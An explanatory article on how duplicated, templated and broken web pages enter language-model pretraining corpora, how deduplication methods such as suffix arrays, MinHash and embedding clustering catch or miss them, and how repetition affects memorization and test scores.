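# How templated, broken and duplicated web pages in pretraining data shape model behaviour

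## What is a web crawl made of, and how does it become training text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a collection of trillions of words. Most of that text comes from the web. Much of the web's raw text is copies of other pages, pages that a program filled in from a template, menus, cookie notices, and fragments damaged somewhere between the server and the archive. Developers remove much of this before training, but they also lose some pages they wanted to keep. Both the flawed pages that remain and the loss of good ones can affect how the finished model behaves.

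A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all N tokens.

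$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens.

Every token counts equally in that sum, whatever page it came from. A passage that occurs a thousand times is therefore counted a thousand times, though each copy affects the model less once the model predicts the passage well. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence of filler about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus from Google. Those copies total about 3.7 million words of training text, although nobody chose to give the sentence that much weight.

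### What the crawler brings back

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit organisation of the same name adds to every month. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages and 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The whole archive contains more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but excludes anything behind a login, including much of social media.

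Repetition begins with the crawl itself. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the month's crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion were at addresses new to the archive. Most of the rest had been crawled before, and many pages do not change between visits. For each page, the archive stores the server's full response, including the HTML, in WARC format and the extracted plain text in WET format. Compressed, the August responses take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain text 5.84, so most of what a crawler collects is markup, scripts and styling.

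Some of the text that remains has one of three defects. A templated page consists of fixed wording with slots for names, dates or products. For example, Lee and colleagues found two advertisements for holiday flights in C4, one for flights from Halifax in Canada to Basel and the other for flights from Maui in the USA to Dubrovnik. Their wording is identical except for the places, the starting month and the number of weekly flights. A program can produce such a page for every pair of airports.

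A duplicated page contains text that also appears at another address or in another crawl. News agency stories are a typical example, since many sites print them. In a collection of sentences from news sites, Lee and colleagues found two items that are identical except that one opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other opens "(AP) - New York officials say". A check for identical texts would miss the pair because of those few words.

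A broken page is one whose captured text is damaged or has no useful content. Common Crawl breaks some pages itself, because its crawler cuts off any page longer than 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025), so a very long document can stop mid-sentence. Other pages were already broken when the crawler fetched them. Two invented examples are a shop's page that contains only the words "Database connection failed, please try again later", and a French page that shows "cafÃ©" instead of "café" because a program read the bytes under the wrong character encoding. Common Crawl stores responses with an error code separately, so an error message ends up among the ordinary pages only when a badly configured server sends it with the code for success.

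### One page through the pipeline

Suppose an amateur astronomer in Aberdeen keeps a page on how to calculate sunset times from latitude. It has a menu, a cookie notice, five paragraphs containing some Scots, several formulas and a table of results for twelve cities. Common Crawl has fetched it nine times over the years, and another website has copied it.

The page is public and short, so the capture is complete. Next, an extractor turns the HTML into plain text. It uses the page's tags, and sometimes features such as block length and link density, to separate the main text from the boilerplate. It should remove the menu and the cookie notice. It may also remove the table, since jusText, a popular extractor, generally drops tables. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same captures through three extractors and then through identical filters. Only 39% of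 the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one, so the choice of extractor determines much of what a corpus contains.

Most pipelines next identify the language of each text, using a small classifier that gives its estimate a confidence score. For the English corpus in *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept documents that scored above 0.5 for English. The astronomer's Scots could lower that score, and so could a page that switches between two languages.

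The next filters are rules of thumb based on counts of words, symbols, letters and repeated lines, regardless of meaning. A low proportion of letters is a fair sign of a garbled page, but formulas also contain few letters, and the CuraWeb team found that the usual rule was removing mathematics and science. They lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.26, relaxed two other rules and dropped five more. Pages that a classifier had labelled as mathematics, science or code were exempt from the rules. Of 39.1 billion documents, 34.2 billion passed, compared with the 12.7 billion that would have passed under the traditional rules.

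Li and colleagues treat that gap as proof that the traditional rules discard too much useful text. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because a looser filter also lets more rubbish through. But their quality classifier, which ran afterwards, kept 23.2 billion documents. At least 10.5 billion documents that the traditional rules would have removed therefore met the classifier's standard, though that standard may not reliably identify useful text.

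Unlike the earlier steps, deduplication compares documents with one another. It should reduce the astronomer's nine captures and the copy on the other site to one text, which may not be the original. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's model *Olmo 3* (2025), keeps the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies. Deduplication can also work on passages inside documents. Lee and colleagues note that this may delete an attribution and leave the content, because many pages repeat the same line of attribution. Deduplication also erases the number of copies, which is a weak sign of quality, presumably because people copy what they find worth copying. The Dolma 3 team accepted this loss and later repeated documents that scored well with their classifier.

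That classifier is the last filter. It scores each page by how closely it resembles examples the developers chose as good. For Dolma 3, these were largely answers to questions and conversations with AI assistants, so a step-by-step explanation of sunset times might score higher than a diary entry about a sunset.

### How much survives

Corpus builders differ in how they order these steps and how strictly they apply each one. The Dolma 3 team applied most of the rules before identifying the language. CuraWeb's builders removed identical documents before applying the rules. The table also includes DCLM-Baseline, an influential corpus that Li, Fang and colleagues built from 200 billion documents (*DataComp-LM*, 2024), and a collection of German academic websites from *RefinedGAW* (2026), whose builders used no quality classifier.

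| Corpus | Source | Documents at the start | Share of them left after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Li and colleagues | 200 billion | English filter and rules 19.9%; deduplication 13.7%; classifier 1.4% |
| Dolma 3, web part | *Olmo 3* | 252.6 billion | rules and English filter 15.4%; deduplication 3.8%; final mix 1.2% |
| CuraWeb | Li and colleagues | 184.9 billion | removal of identical documents 22.4%; blocklist and rules 18.5%; classifier 12.5%; further deduplication 3.5% |
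| German Academic Web | *RefinedGAW* | 1.88 billion | extraction and minimum length 42%; removal of identical documents 5.9% |

The starting counts include every repeat visit to the same page, and the last cut usually reflects how much text the developers wanted, so these percentages do not measure how much of the web is junk. In the German data, removing repeats eliminated 94% of the captures with no quality filter other than a minimum length of 300 characters. Collections of archived Portuguese web pages also overlap a good deal. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) cut its corpus from 176 to 41 billion tokens by applying a quality classifier and removing text that occurred in more than one collection.

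Dolma 3 reuses DCLM's extracted text for the crawls that both cover, but deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that reached that step in Dolma 3 and under a third in DCLM-Baseline (first two rows of the table). How many copies a model is trained on depends heavily on how its developers looked for them.

Other recent corpora depart from the pattern in more basic ways. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, attached quality signals to every document before filtering, then set the thresholds to keep as much mathematics and code as possible, producing 24 trillion tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that adjusts its settings to each language's statistics, on the grounds that one fixed set of filters suits some languages badly. The pipeline also restores some of the repetition after deduplication.

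NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a later version, for which a language model rephrased medium-to-high-quality pages from 110 crawls, adding 2.1 trillion tokens. Such text takes its content from the web but is no longer web text in the ordinary sense. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) instead assembled about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text in *Common Corpus*.

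These are all open projects, but the companies behind the leading models publish little about their pipelines. The DCLM team complained in 2024 that details of training sets were becoming rarer, even for models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens of text, is one partial exception, since it outlines the usual sequence of extraction, rules, deduplication and classifiers. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which flawed pages went into the training data.

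### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers study the effects of such pages in three ways, which differ greatly in what they can prove. The simplest is to count what is in a corpus. Lee and colleagues counted 3.04% of C4's documents as near-duplicates, and found that 7.18% of its tokens lay in passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred elsewhere word for word. Such figures describe what a model could have learned, but don't show whether it did.

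A second method compares finished models with the corpora they were trained on. Lee and colleagues examined about 200,000 outputs of GPT-Neo, an early open model, and found that more than 5% of the tokens belonged to 50-token passages from its training corpus. The model was evidently copying, but the comparison does not show how much of the copying came from repetition in the corpus and how much from the model's size, the length of its training or the way the researchers sampled its output. Comparing two released models does not isolate the effect of the data either, because they usually differ in all of these.

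Only the third method, training models that are identical except for their data, shows cause. Lee and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter design on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. The share of copied tokens in the models' unprompted output fell roughly tenfold with deduplication. The control is slightly imperfect because each model made about two passes over its own corpus, so the models trained on the smaller, deduplicated versions had somewhat shorter training runs. That difference is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop.

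Experiments like this are expensive, so nearly all of them use small models. Their results may hold for larger ones. When the DCLM team compared ten ways of preparing data, scores at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters had correlations of 0.885 and 0.919 with scores at 7 billion. The largest commercial models are far larger than any of these. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li and colleagues repeated the same small training runs three times and found that average benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point, more than the 0.3 points that separated the two extractors under test. A one-point advantage from a single pair of runs may therefore be luck. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline, 1.8 points on average at 3 billion parameters, is more believable because it held when training was extended from 200 billion tokens to a trillion. But these benchmarks test knowledge, reading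 and reasoning, and a model can improve on them without becoming less likely to recite its training text.

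## How are duplicate pages found, and which ones slip through?

Web corpora are too large to compare every page with every other page. C4 alone has about 365 million documents, which form about 67 quadrillion pairs, so every practical method relies on a shortcut.

The shortcut that takes the least computation is a hash, a short code computed from a page's text. Identical pages have identical codes, so sorting the codes brings the copies together. This step alone removed more than three quarters of the documents that went into CuraWeb. But changing a single character gives a page a completely different code, so a visitor counter or the current date in a footer is enough to hide a copy.

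### Repeated passages

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages that recur word for word anywhere in a corpus. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six, one starting at each letter. Sorted alphabetically, with their starting positions in parentheses, they are a (6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5) and nana (3). The suffix array is the list of those positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

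A string that occurs twice begins two different suffixes, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" must occur at both position 4 and position 2. A program can therefore find every repeat in one pass by comparing each suffix only with the next. To search a corpus, the program first joins all the documents into one long sequence. Lee and colleagues built the array for C4's 350 gigabytes in under 12 hours on a single 96-core machine, and removing the repeats took less than another hour.

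The team also had to decide how long a match must be to count as copying. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. They inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no accidental ones, and doubled the threshold to 50 to be safe. As a result, copied passages of 25 to 49 tokens stay in the corpus.

Small edits also defeat the method, because one changed word splits a long match into two shorter ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) looked for edited copies in The Pile, an older open corpus. Of the passages that an exact search had found to be duplicated, almost 30% also had at least one copy with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10% of them, there were as many edited copies as exact ones. Four replacements can be enough to escape a 50-token threshold, because if one falls in each quarter of a 100-token passage, the longest unchanged run is at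 most 48 tokens.

Passage matching is still useful after duplicate pages have been removed from a corpus. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied it to FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus whose builders had already removed near-identical pages. Repeated passages had survived, either because they made up too little of each page to make the pages near-identical or because a page combined sections from several others. The team kept the first copy of each passage and deleted the later ones. To handle the volume, they searched each crawl in separate parts, so a passage could still survive once in each part.

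### Near-copies and templates

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, compares whole pages and can match them despite small differences. It treats a page as the set of its sequences of consecutive words, usually five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of sequences they have in common, divided by the number that occur in either.

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

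Computing this for every pair would take too long, so MinHash estimates it from a short signature of each page. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to each sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every sequence in the two pages combined is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two pages' minimums match when that sequence occurs on both pages, which happens with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a list of minimums, which is its signature.

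The program then divides the signature into r buckets of b numbers each. Two pages become a candidate pair if all b numbers agree in at least one bucket. A given bucket agrees with probability s^b, and all r buckets fail to agree with probability (1 − s^b)^r. The chance of a match is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues chose b = 20 and r = 450, which requires 9,000 hash functions. The chance of a match is then about 99% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 2% at 0.6. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 buckets of 8 hash functions to save computing time. This makes the cut-off less sharp, with a 92% chance of a match at 0.8 and 56% at 0.7.

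These curves are unkind to anyone trying to catch templated pages. A word in the middle of a page belongs to five different five-word sequences, so changing it destroys all five. Take an invented page of 104 words, which has 100 such sequences, and a second page from the same template that differs from it in a few single words, spaced well apart. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Words that differ | Jaccard similarity | 450 buckets of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 14 buckets of 8 (Penedo and colleagues) |
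|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.82 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 66% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 13% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2% | 21% |

When five words differ, the two pages still share 95% of their wording, but the stricter settings almost always miss the pair. Longer pages with the same five slots would be much easier to catch, so short pages with many slots are the most likely to be missed.

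Two further steps affect which pages are caught. Lee and colleagues compared the candidates directly and required both a Jaccard similarity and an edit similarity of at least 0.8. Edit similarity is based on the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one page into the other. This check can only reduce the number of pages caught. Two pages offering parking near different restaurants had an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, as did two pages comparing the prices of different hospitals. Clustering can increase the number of pages caught. If page A matches C and C matches B, both pipelines put all three in one cluster, even when A and B would not match each other. A large family of templated pages may therefore be caught through matches between its closest members.

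### What the counts showed in 2021

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four English corpora that researchers were using at the time.

| Corpus | Documents that were near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4, web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews, news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word, news sentences | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B, English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

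The sentence corpus has so few long repeats mainly because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. More surprisingly, C4 and RealNews contain duplicates even though their builders had already tried to remove them. The RealNews builders hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so when one copy of a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia began with a photo caption, both copies got in.

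Duplication in C4 was very uneven. About 1.8 million of the near-duplicate clusters were pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. All 4,883 pages from one website were near-duplicates. One exact repeat, a notice about downloading wallpaper images, occurred 40,340 times. Much of the near-duplicated text came from templates.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019, so the figures leave out copies of the same page collected in different crawls, which make up much of a corpus built from dozens of crawls.

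### Copies in meaning

None of these methods can detect a translation or a thorough paraphrase, so developers use embeddings to find them. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Developers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

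*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how SemDeDup, a method by Abbas and colleagues, uses a small language model with 125 million parameters to turn each document in C4 into an embedding. SemDeDup groups the embeddings into clusters and compares only documents in the same cluster, which avoids most of the 67 quadrillion comparisons needed to check every pair. It then deletes documents whose embeddings are too close to another document's.

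*ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied such a procedure to a corpus of text about manufacturing. It ran MinHash first, then sorted the remaining documents into 1,000 clusters and removed any that lay within a distance of 0.15 of another. The two steps together removed about 80% of the documents. The MinHash step used only 20 buckets of 20, which by the formula above catches about 21% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. The second step therefore probably removed many ordinary near-copies that the first had missed, so the 80% figure doesn't show that most of the removed documents were paraphrases.

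For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues examined the pages that remained after MinHash deduplication. They found many repeat captures of pages that had changed slightly between crawls, and large clusters of templated pages, such as tax rates for different jurisdictions, salary calculators for each state and reference sheets for colour codes. Some of these clusters had hundreds of thousands of pages, and up to 99.96% of the pages in a cluster were redundant by the team's measure.

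Li and colleagues call such pages semantically equivalent, which seems too strong. Two tax pages with the same wording but different rates give a model repeated text, but also two different facts. If a program keeps only one page from the cluster, the other rates are lost unless they appear elsewhere in the corpus. Ideally, the program would keep the numbers and drop the repeated wording, but a method that accepts or rejects whole pages cannot do this.

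A simple similarity threshold also removes pages that are not duplicates. Technical documents on the same subject share much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings lie close together. In the CuraWeb team's tests, treating every pair with a similarity of 0.99 or more as duplicates gave a false positive rate of 37.5%. The team therefore assigns points to each match and adds them up. Even the closest kind of match counts for 8 points, and a document needs more than that to be removed, so a single match is never enough. This lowered the false positive rate in that similarity range to 28%, which is still high for a step that deletes text.

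Corpus size also matters. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and measured how close documents were, on average, to their nearest neighbours.

Some crowding is inevitable, because adding documents to the same space brings them closer together. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, the average gap Δ (1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour) would shrink with the number of documents N according to a power law, where d is the number of dimensions:

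$$\Delta \propto N^{-2/d}$$

If d were 20, for example, ten times as many documents would narrow the gap by about 21%. The real gaps followed a law of this form in samples of up to about a million documents, but above 10 million they shrank much faster than the law predicted. In Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, this faster shrinking began at samples about ten times smaller.

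A developer who tests deduplication on a small sample will therefore underestimate how many close neighbours the full corpus contains. This may matter more for capable models, since Kazdan and colleagues also found that these respond more similarly in training to texts with the same meaning. But some close neighbours may not be duplicates, because the study used EmbeddingGemma-300m, which produced many false matches even at the highest similarities in the CuraWeb team's tests. A corpus of educational pages also covers a narrower range of subjects than the whole web, so close neighbours may appear sooner as it grows. The synthetic result comes from one corpus, and other ways of generating text could produce more variety.

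### Within one crawl or across all of them

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They expected more thorough deduplication to produce a better model, so they worked from the newest crawl to the oldest, removing every page that matched a page in a newer crawl. The oldest crawls lost as much as 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall.

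The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion of those tokens. It scored barely better on benchmarks than the same design trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far below a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. The team then deduplicated each crawl separately, ignoring copies in other crawls. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 350 billion of them matched the RefinedWeb model.

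To understand why, they examined a crawl from late 2013. They trained one model on the tenth of its text that had survived deduplication across all crawls, and another on the text that had been removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text was better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the part they had kept.

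This is less surprising given that the program kept only the newest capture of each page. If a good page stayed online for ten years, its 2013 capture was deleted. The pages left in the 2013 crawl had no close match in any later crawl, and many of them may have been short-lived spam. If a useful page appears in all 96 crawls and a spam page in only one, deduplicating each crawl separately leaves 96 copies of the useful page and one of the spam page. Deduplicating across all crawls leaves one of each, which greatly increases the spam's share of the corpus.

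Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing enormous clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages. Reducing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies, roughly the number of crawls, may do harm. In a companion report, Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, gives some further evidence that deduplicating across all crawls kept the wrong pages. In a crawl from 2015, the share of characters in duplicated lines was 0.53% when each crawl was deduplicated separately and 1.1% when all crawls were deduplicated together. The team also tried four lighter ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping only one page per web address, but all four lowered the scores.

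The 2013 experiment is good evidence that the surviving text was worse, at least in an old crawl. The proposed boundary of about 100 copies is more speculative, because the team did not train models on corpora that differed only in which cluster sizes had been reduced. Hugging Face also notes that better quality filters might weaken the effect by removing the junk that deduplication leaves behind. Developers can then choose which pages to repeat, as the Dolma 3 team did, instead of letting repetition depend on how often a crawler visited each page.

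The test models were trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. A page with 96 copies in the full corpus would appear fewer than two times in such a sample, on average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on the whole corpus, which contains all 96 copies.

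## Do models recite what the web repeats?

Language models are far more likely to recite text that appears many times in their training data than text that appears once. One group of early models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as passages with one. Deduplication reduces recitation by a factor of ten or more in some comparisons, but hardly at all in others. These results differ partly because researchers define memorization in different ways and so measure different things.

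### How researchers measure memorization

Researchers measure recitation most directly by having a model generate text, with or without a prompt, and counting how much of it matches the training data word for word, often in stretches of at least 50 tokens.

Membership inference uses a model's loss on a text to judge whether the model trained on it. A low loss is weak evidence by itself because any model can predict some texts easily, so researchers often divide it by a second model's loss on the same text. They usually report the result as an AUC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

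Counterfactual memorization is the difference that training on a text makes to a model's prediction of it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

S is a random part of the corpus, A(S) is a model trained on that part, and M is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. For each of three corpora, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the team could use the same 400 models to score every document in a corpus.

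Models can recite some pages that have a low counterfactual score. In an invented example, a software licence appears on thousands of pages. Models trained on one particular copy might predict 95% of its tokens, and models not trained on that copy might predict 94%, because they trained on the other copies. The counterfactual score is the difference, only 0.01, yet all of the models may be able to recite the licence.

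Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in a corpus of news articles. Two articles about stock options, written from one template, had counterfactual scores of about 0.036, while a report entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Among the 38,000 or so articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) also found that near-duplicates greatly lowered a text's score, even when a small model could almost reproduce the text. A low counterfactual score is therefore not evidence that a model won't recite a text.

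### How recitation grows with the number of copies

The models that Lee and colleagues trained on C4 provide the most direct evidence that repetition causes recitation. The team generated 100,000 unprompted texts of up to 512 tokens from each model and counted the tokens in copied 50-token passages.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
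| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, the two deduplicated models copied about 10 and 14 times less than the original model. After two passes, they copied about 6 and 9 times less. Copying rose in both deduplicated models, possibly because a second pass repeats the data. But it fell slightly in the original model, and some of these changes may be noise because there was only one large model per dataset.

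Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When a document had duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original data continued it almost word for word more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied more after these prompts than after prompts from unique documents. Deduplication may have missed some copies, or the repeated text may have been easier to predict.

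*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how recitation depends on the number of copies by counting how often 100-character strings occurred in the training data and in the unprompted output of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A string with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, whereas it would have appeared only ten times as often if the models had matched the training frequencies. Doubling the number of training passes roughly tripled recitation, whether a string had few copies or many.

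Membership inference also worked better on repeated text. The AUC was as high as 0.90 for strings with many copies and close to 0.5, or chance, for strings with one. But some single-copy strings were quite easy to detect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of strings outside the training data, the best method identified about 10% of the single-copy strings, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

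Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used prompts taken from the training data itself. They studied the GPT-Neo family, which has 125 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on The Pile. They selected about 500,000 sequences with widely varying numbers of copies, gave the models everything but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the models completed it exactly. The share they completed rose with the logarithm of the number of copies c:

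$$\text{share recited} \approx a + b \log c$$

Each doubling of the copies therefore added about the same number of percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points. Longer prompts also raised the share of sequences that the largest model completed, from 33% after 50 tokens to 65% after 450, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized.

The logarithm and the cube are compatible because they describe different quantities. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of sequences that a model completes when given the correct opening, which cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a string without being given its opening, and that frequency can keep growing after the model has learned the string perfectly.

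Repeated text might also be easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly lists of numbers, common phrases and repeated tokens, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So most of the recitation came from training on The Pile. But the sample contained far more repeated text than The Pile as a whole. From a random sample, the team estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model could recite at least 1% of the corpus.

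How easily a model memorizes a string depends on the string's content as well as its number of copies. T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in text, memorized strings with 138 to 158 copies more easily than strings with 159 to 196, because many strings in the first group were mostly blank space.

More recent work questions how much of this output is memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", for example, simply because that is a common placeholder name. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized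 had common continuations of this kind. The new measure correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, though in a test of only 50 phrases.

The new measure counts less text as memorized, but the models may still recite as much as earlier studies found. If a footer follows thousands of different articles, a model is likely to produce it after many openings, so the measure would treat it as common text even if the model reproduces it perfectly. When an article is copied whole a thousand times, its text always follows the same opening, so it should still count as memorized. This distinction is useful for privacy, where the concern is a particular person's details, but boilerplate in an answer is still recited from the web, even if the measure doesn't count it as memorized.

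### Near-copies count too

Counts of exact copies leave out pages that differ in a few words. To test whether such pages matter, Shilov and colleagues generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each sequence into one of 100 public-domain books. Either all ten copies were identical, or nine had some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model by training it briefly on the books, and used membership inference to tell the inserted sequences from 100 others they had left out.

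| Copies in the training data | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, nine of them with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, nine of them with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

If only exact copies counted, the altered versions would have left the score at 0.59. Because the researchers chose which text to repeat, the result cannot come from repeated text being easier to predict. But the books contained only 8.7 million tokens, and the scores depended heavily on how fast the model learned. The effect may be much larger or smaller in pretraining, where billions of tokens can separate two copies.

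*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later version of the study, repeats the test on GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2. This time the researchers continued pretraining, though they again started from finished models. They also converted the scores into a more useful number, the fraction of an exact copy that each near-copy is worth. A near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19.

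A copy with one random token inserted after every 20 tokens was still worth 0.83 of an exact copy. Changing the order of tokens had a larger effect, and reversing the relative order of only 10% of token pairs cut the value to about 0.53.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by three language models were worth only 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34 of an exact copy, and the paraphrases worth the most kept the most four-word sequences from the original. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly distorts the meaning, were worth 0.43. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which announced the study, therefore goes too far in stating that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is roughly true of light edits, but not of the experiment's paraphrases.

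Templated pages are close to the ideal case, since they keep most of their wording in the same order. Shilov and colleagues found many of them in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose builders had already removed near-identical documents. For example, it contained a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ in little more than the name and a few details. The team took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the corpus for similar text. They extrapolated to the whole corpus and estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 more near-copies within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50.

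In the experiments, each near-copy within 14 edits had 0.6 to 1.0 times the effect of an exact copy. If that holds in pretraining, a SlimPajama sequence with 1,000 exact copies has had the effect of about 3,400 to 5,000 exact copies, counting its near-copies. Studies that count only exact copies in a web corpus may therefore understate how much repetition it takes to make a model recite something, which affects how to read the earlier curves.

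### Inflated test scores

Repetition also affects tests of how well models predict new text. Developers usually set aside part of a corpus as a validation set for these tests, but copies of the same page can end up in both the training and validation sets. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of the pages in C4's validation set had a near-duplicate in the training set, as did 14.35% of the articles in RealNews's. The much-repeated sentence about wedding designs appeared another 61 times in C4's validation set.

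The effect on reported perplexity was sometimes large. The language models Transformer-XL and GROVER were trained on the One Billion Word sentences and RealNews, respectively.

| Model | Whole test set | Items with a near-duplicate in training | Unique items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity on duplicated items was less than half its perplexity on unique ones. Its overall perplexity was only about 8% lower than on unique items, because duplicates were a small part of the test. But an error of that size can change which of two similar models looks better, and it favours the one that memorizes more.

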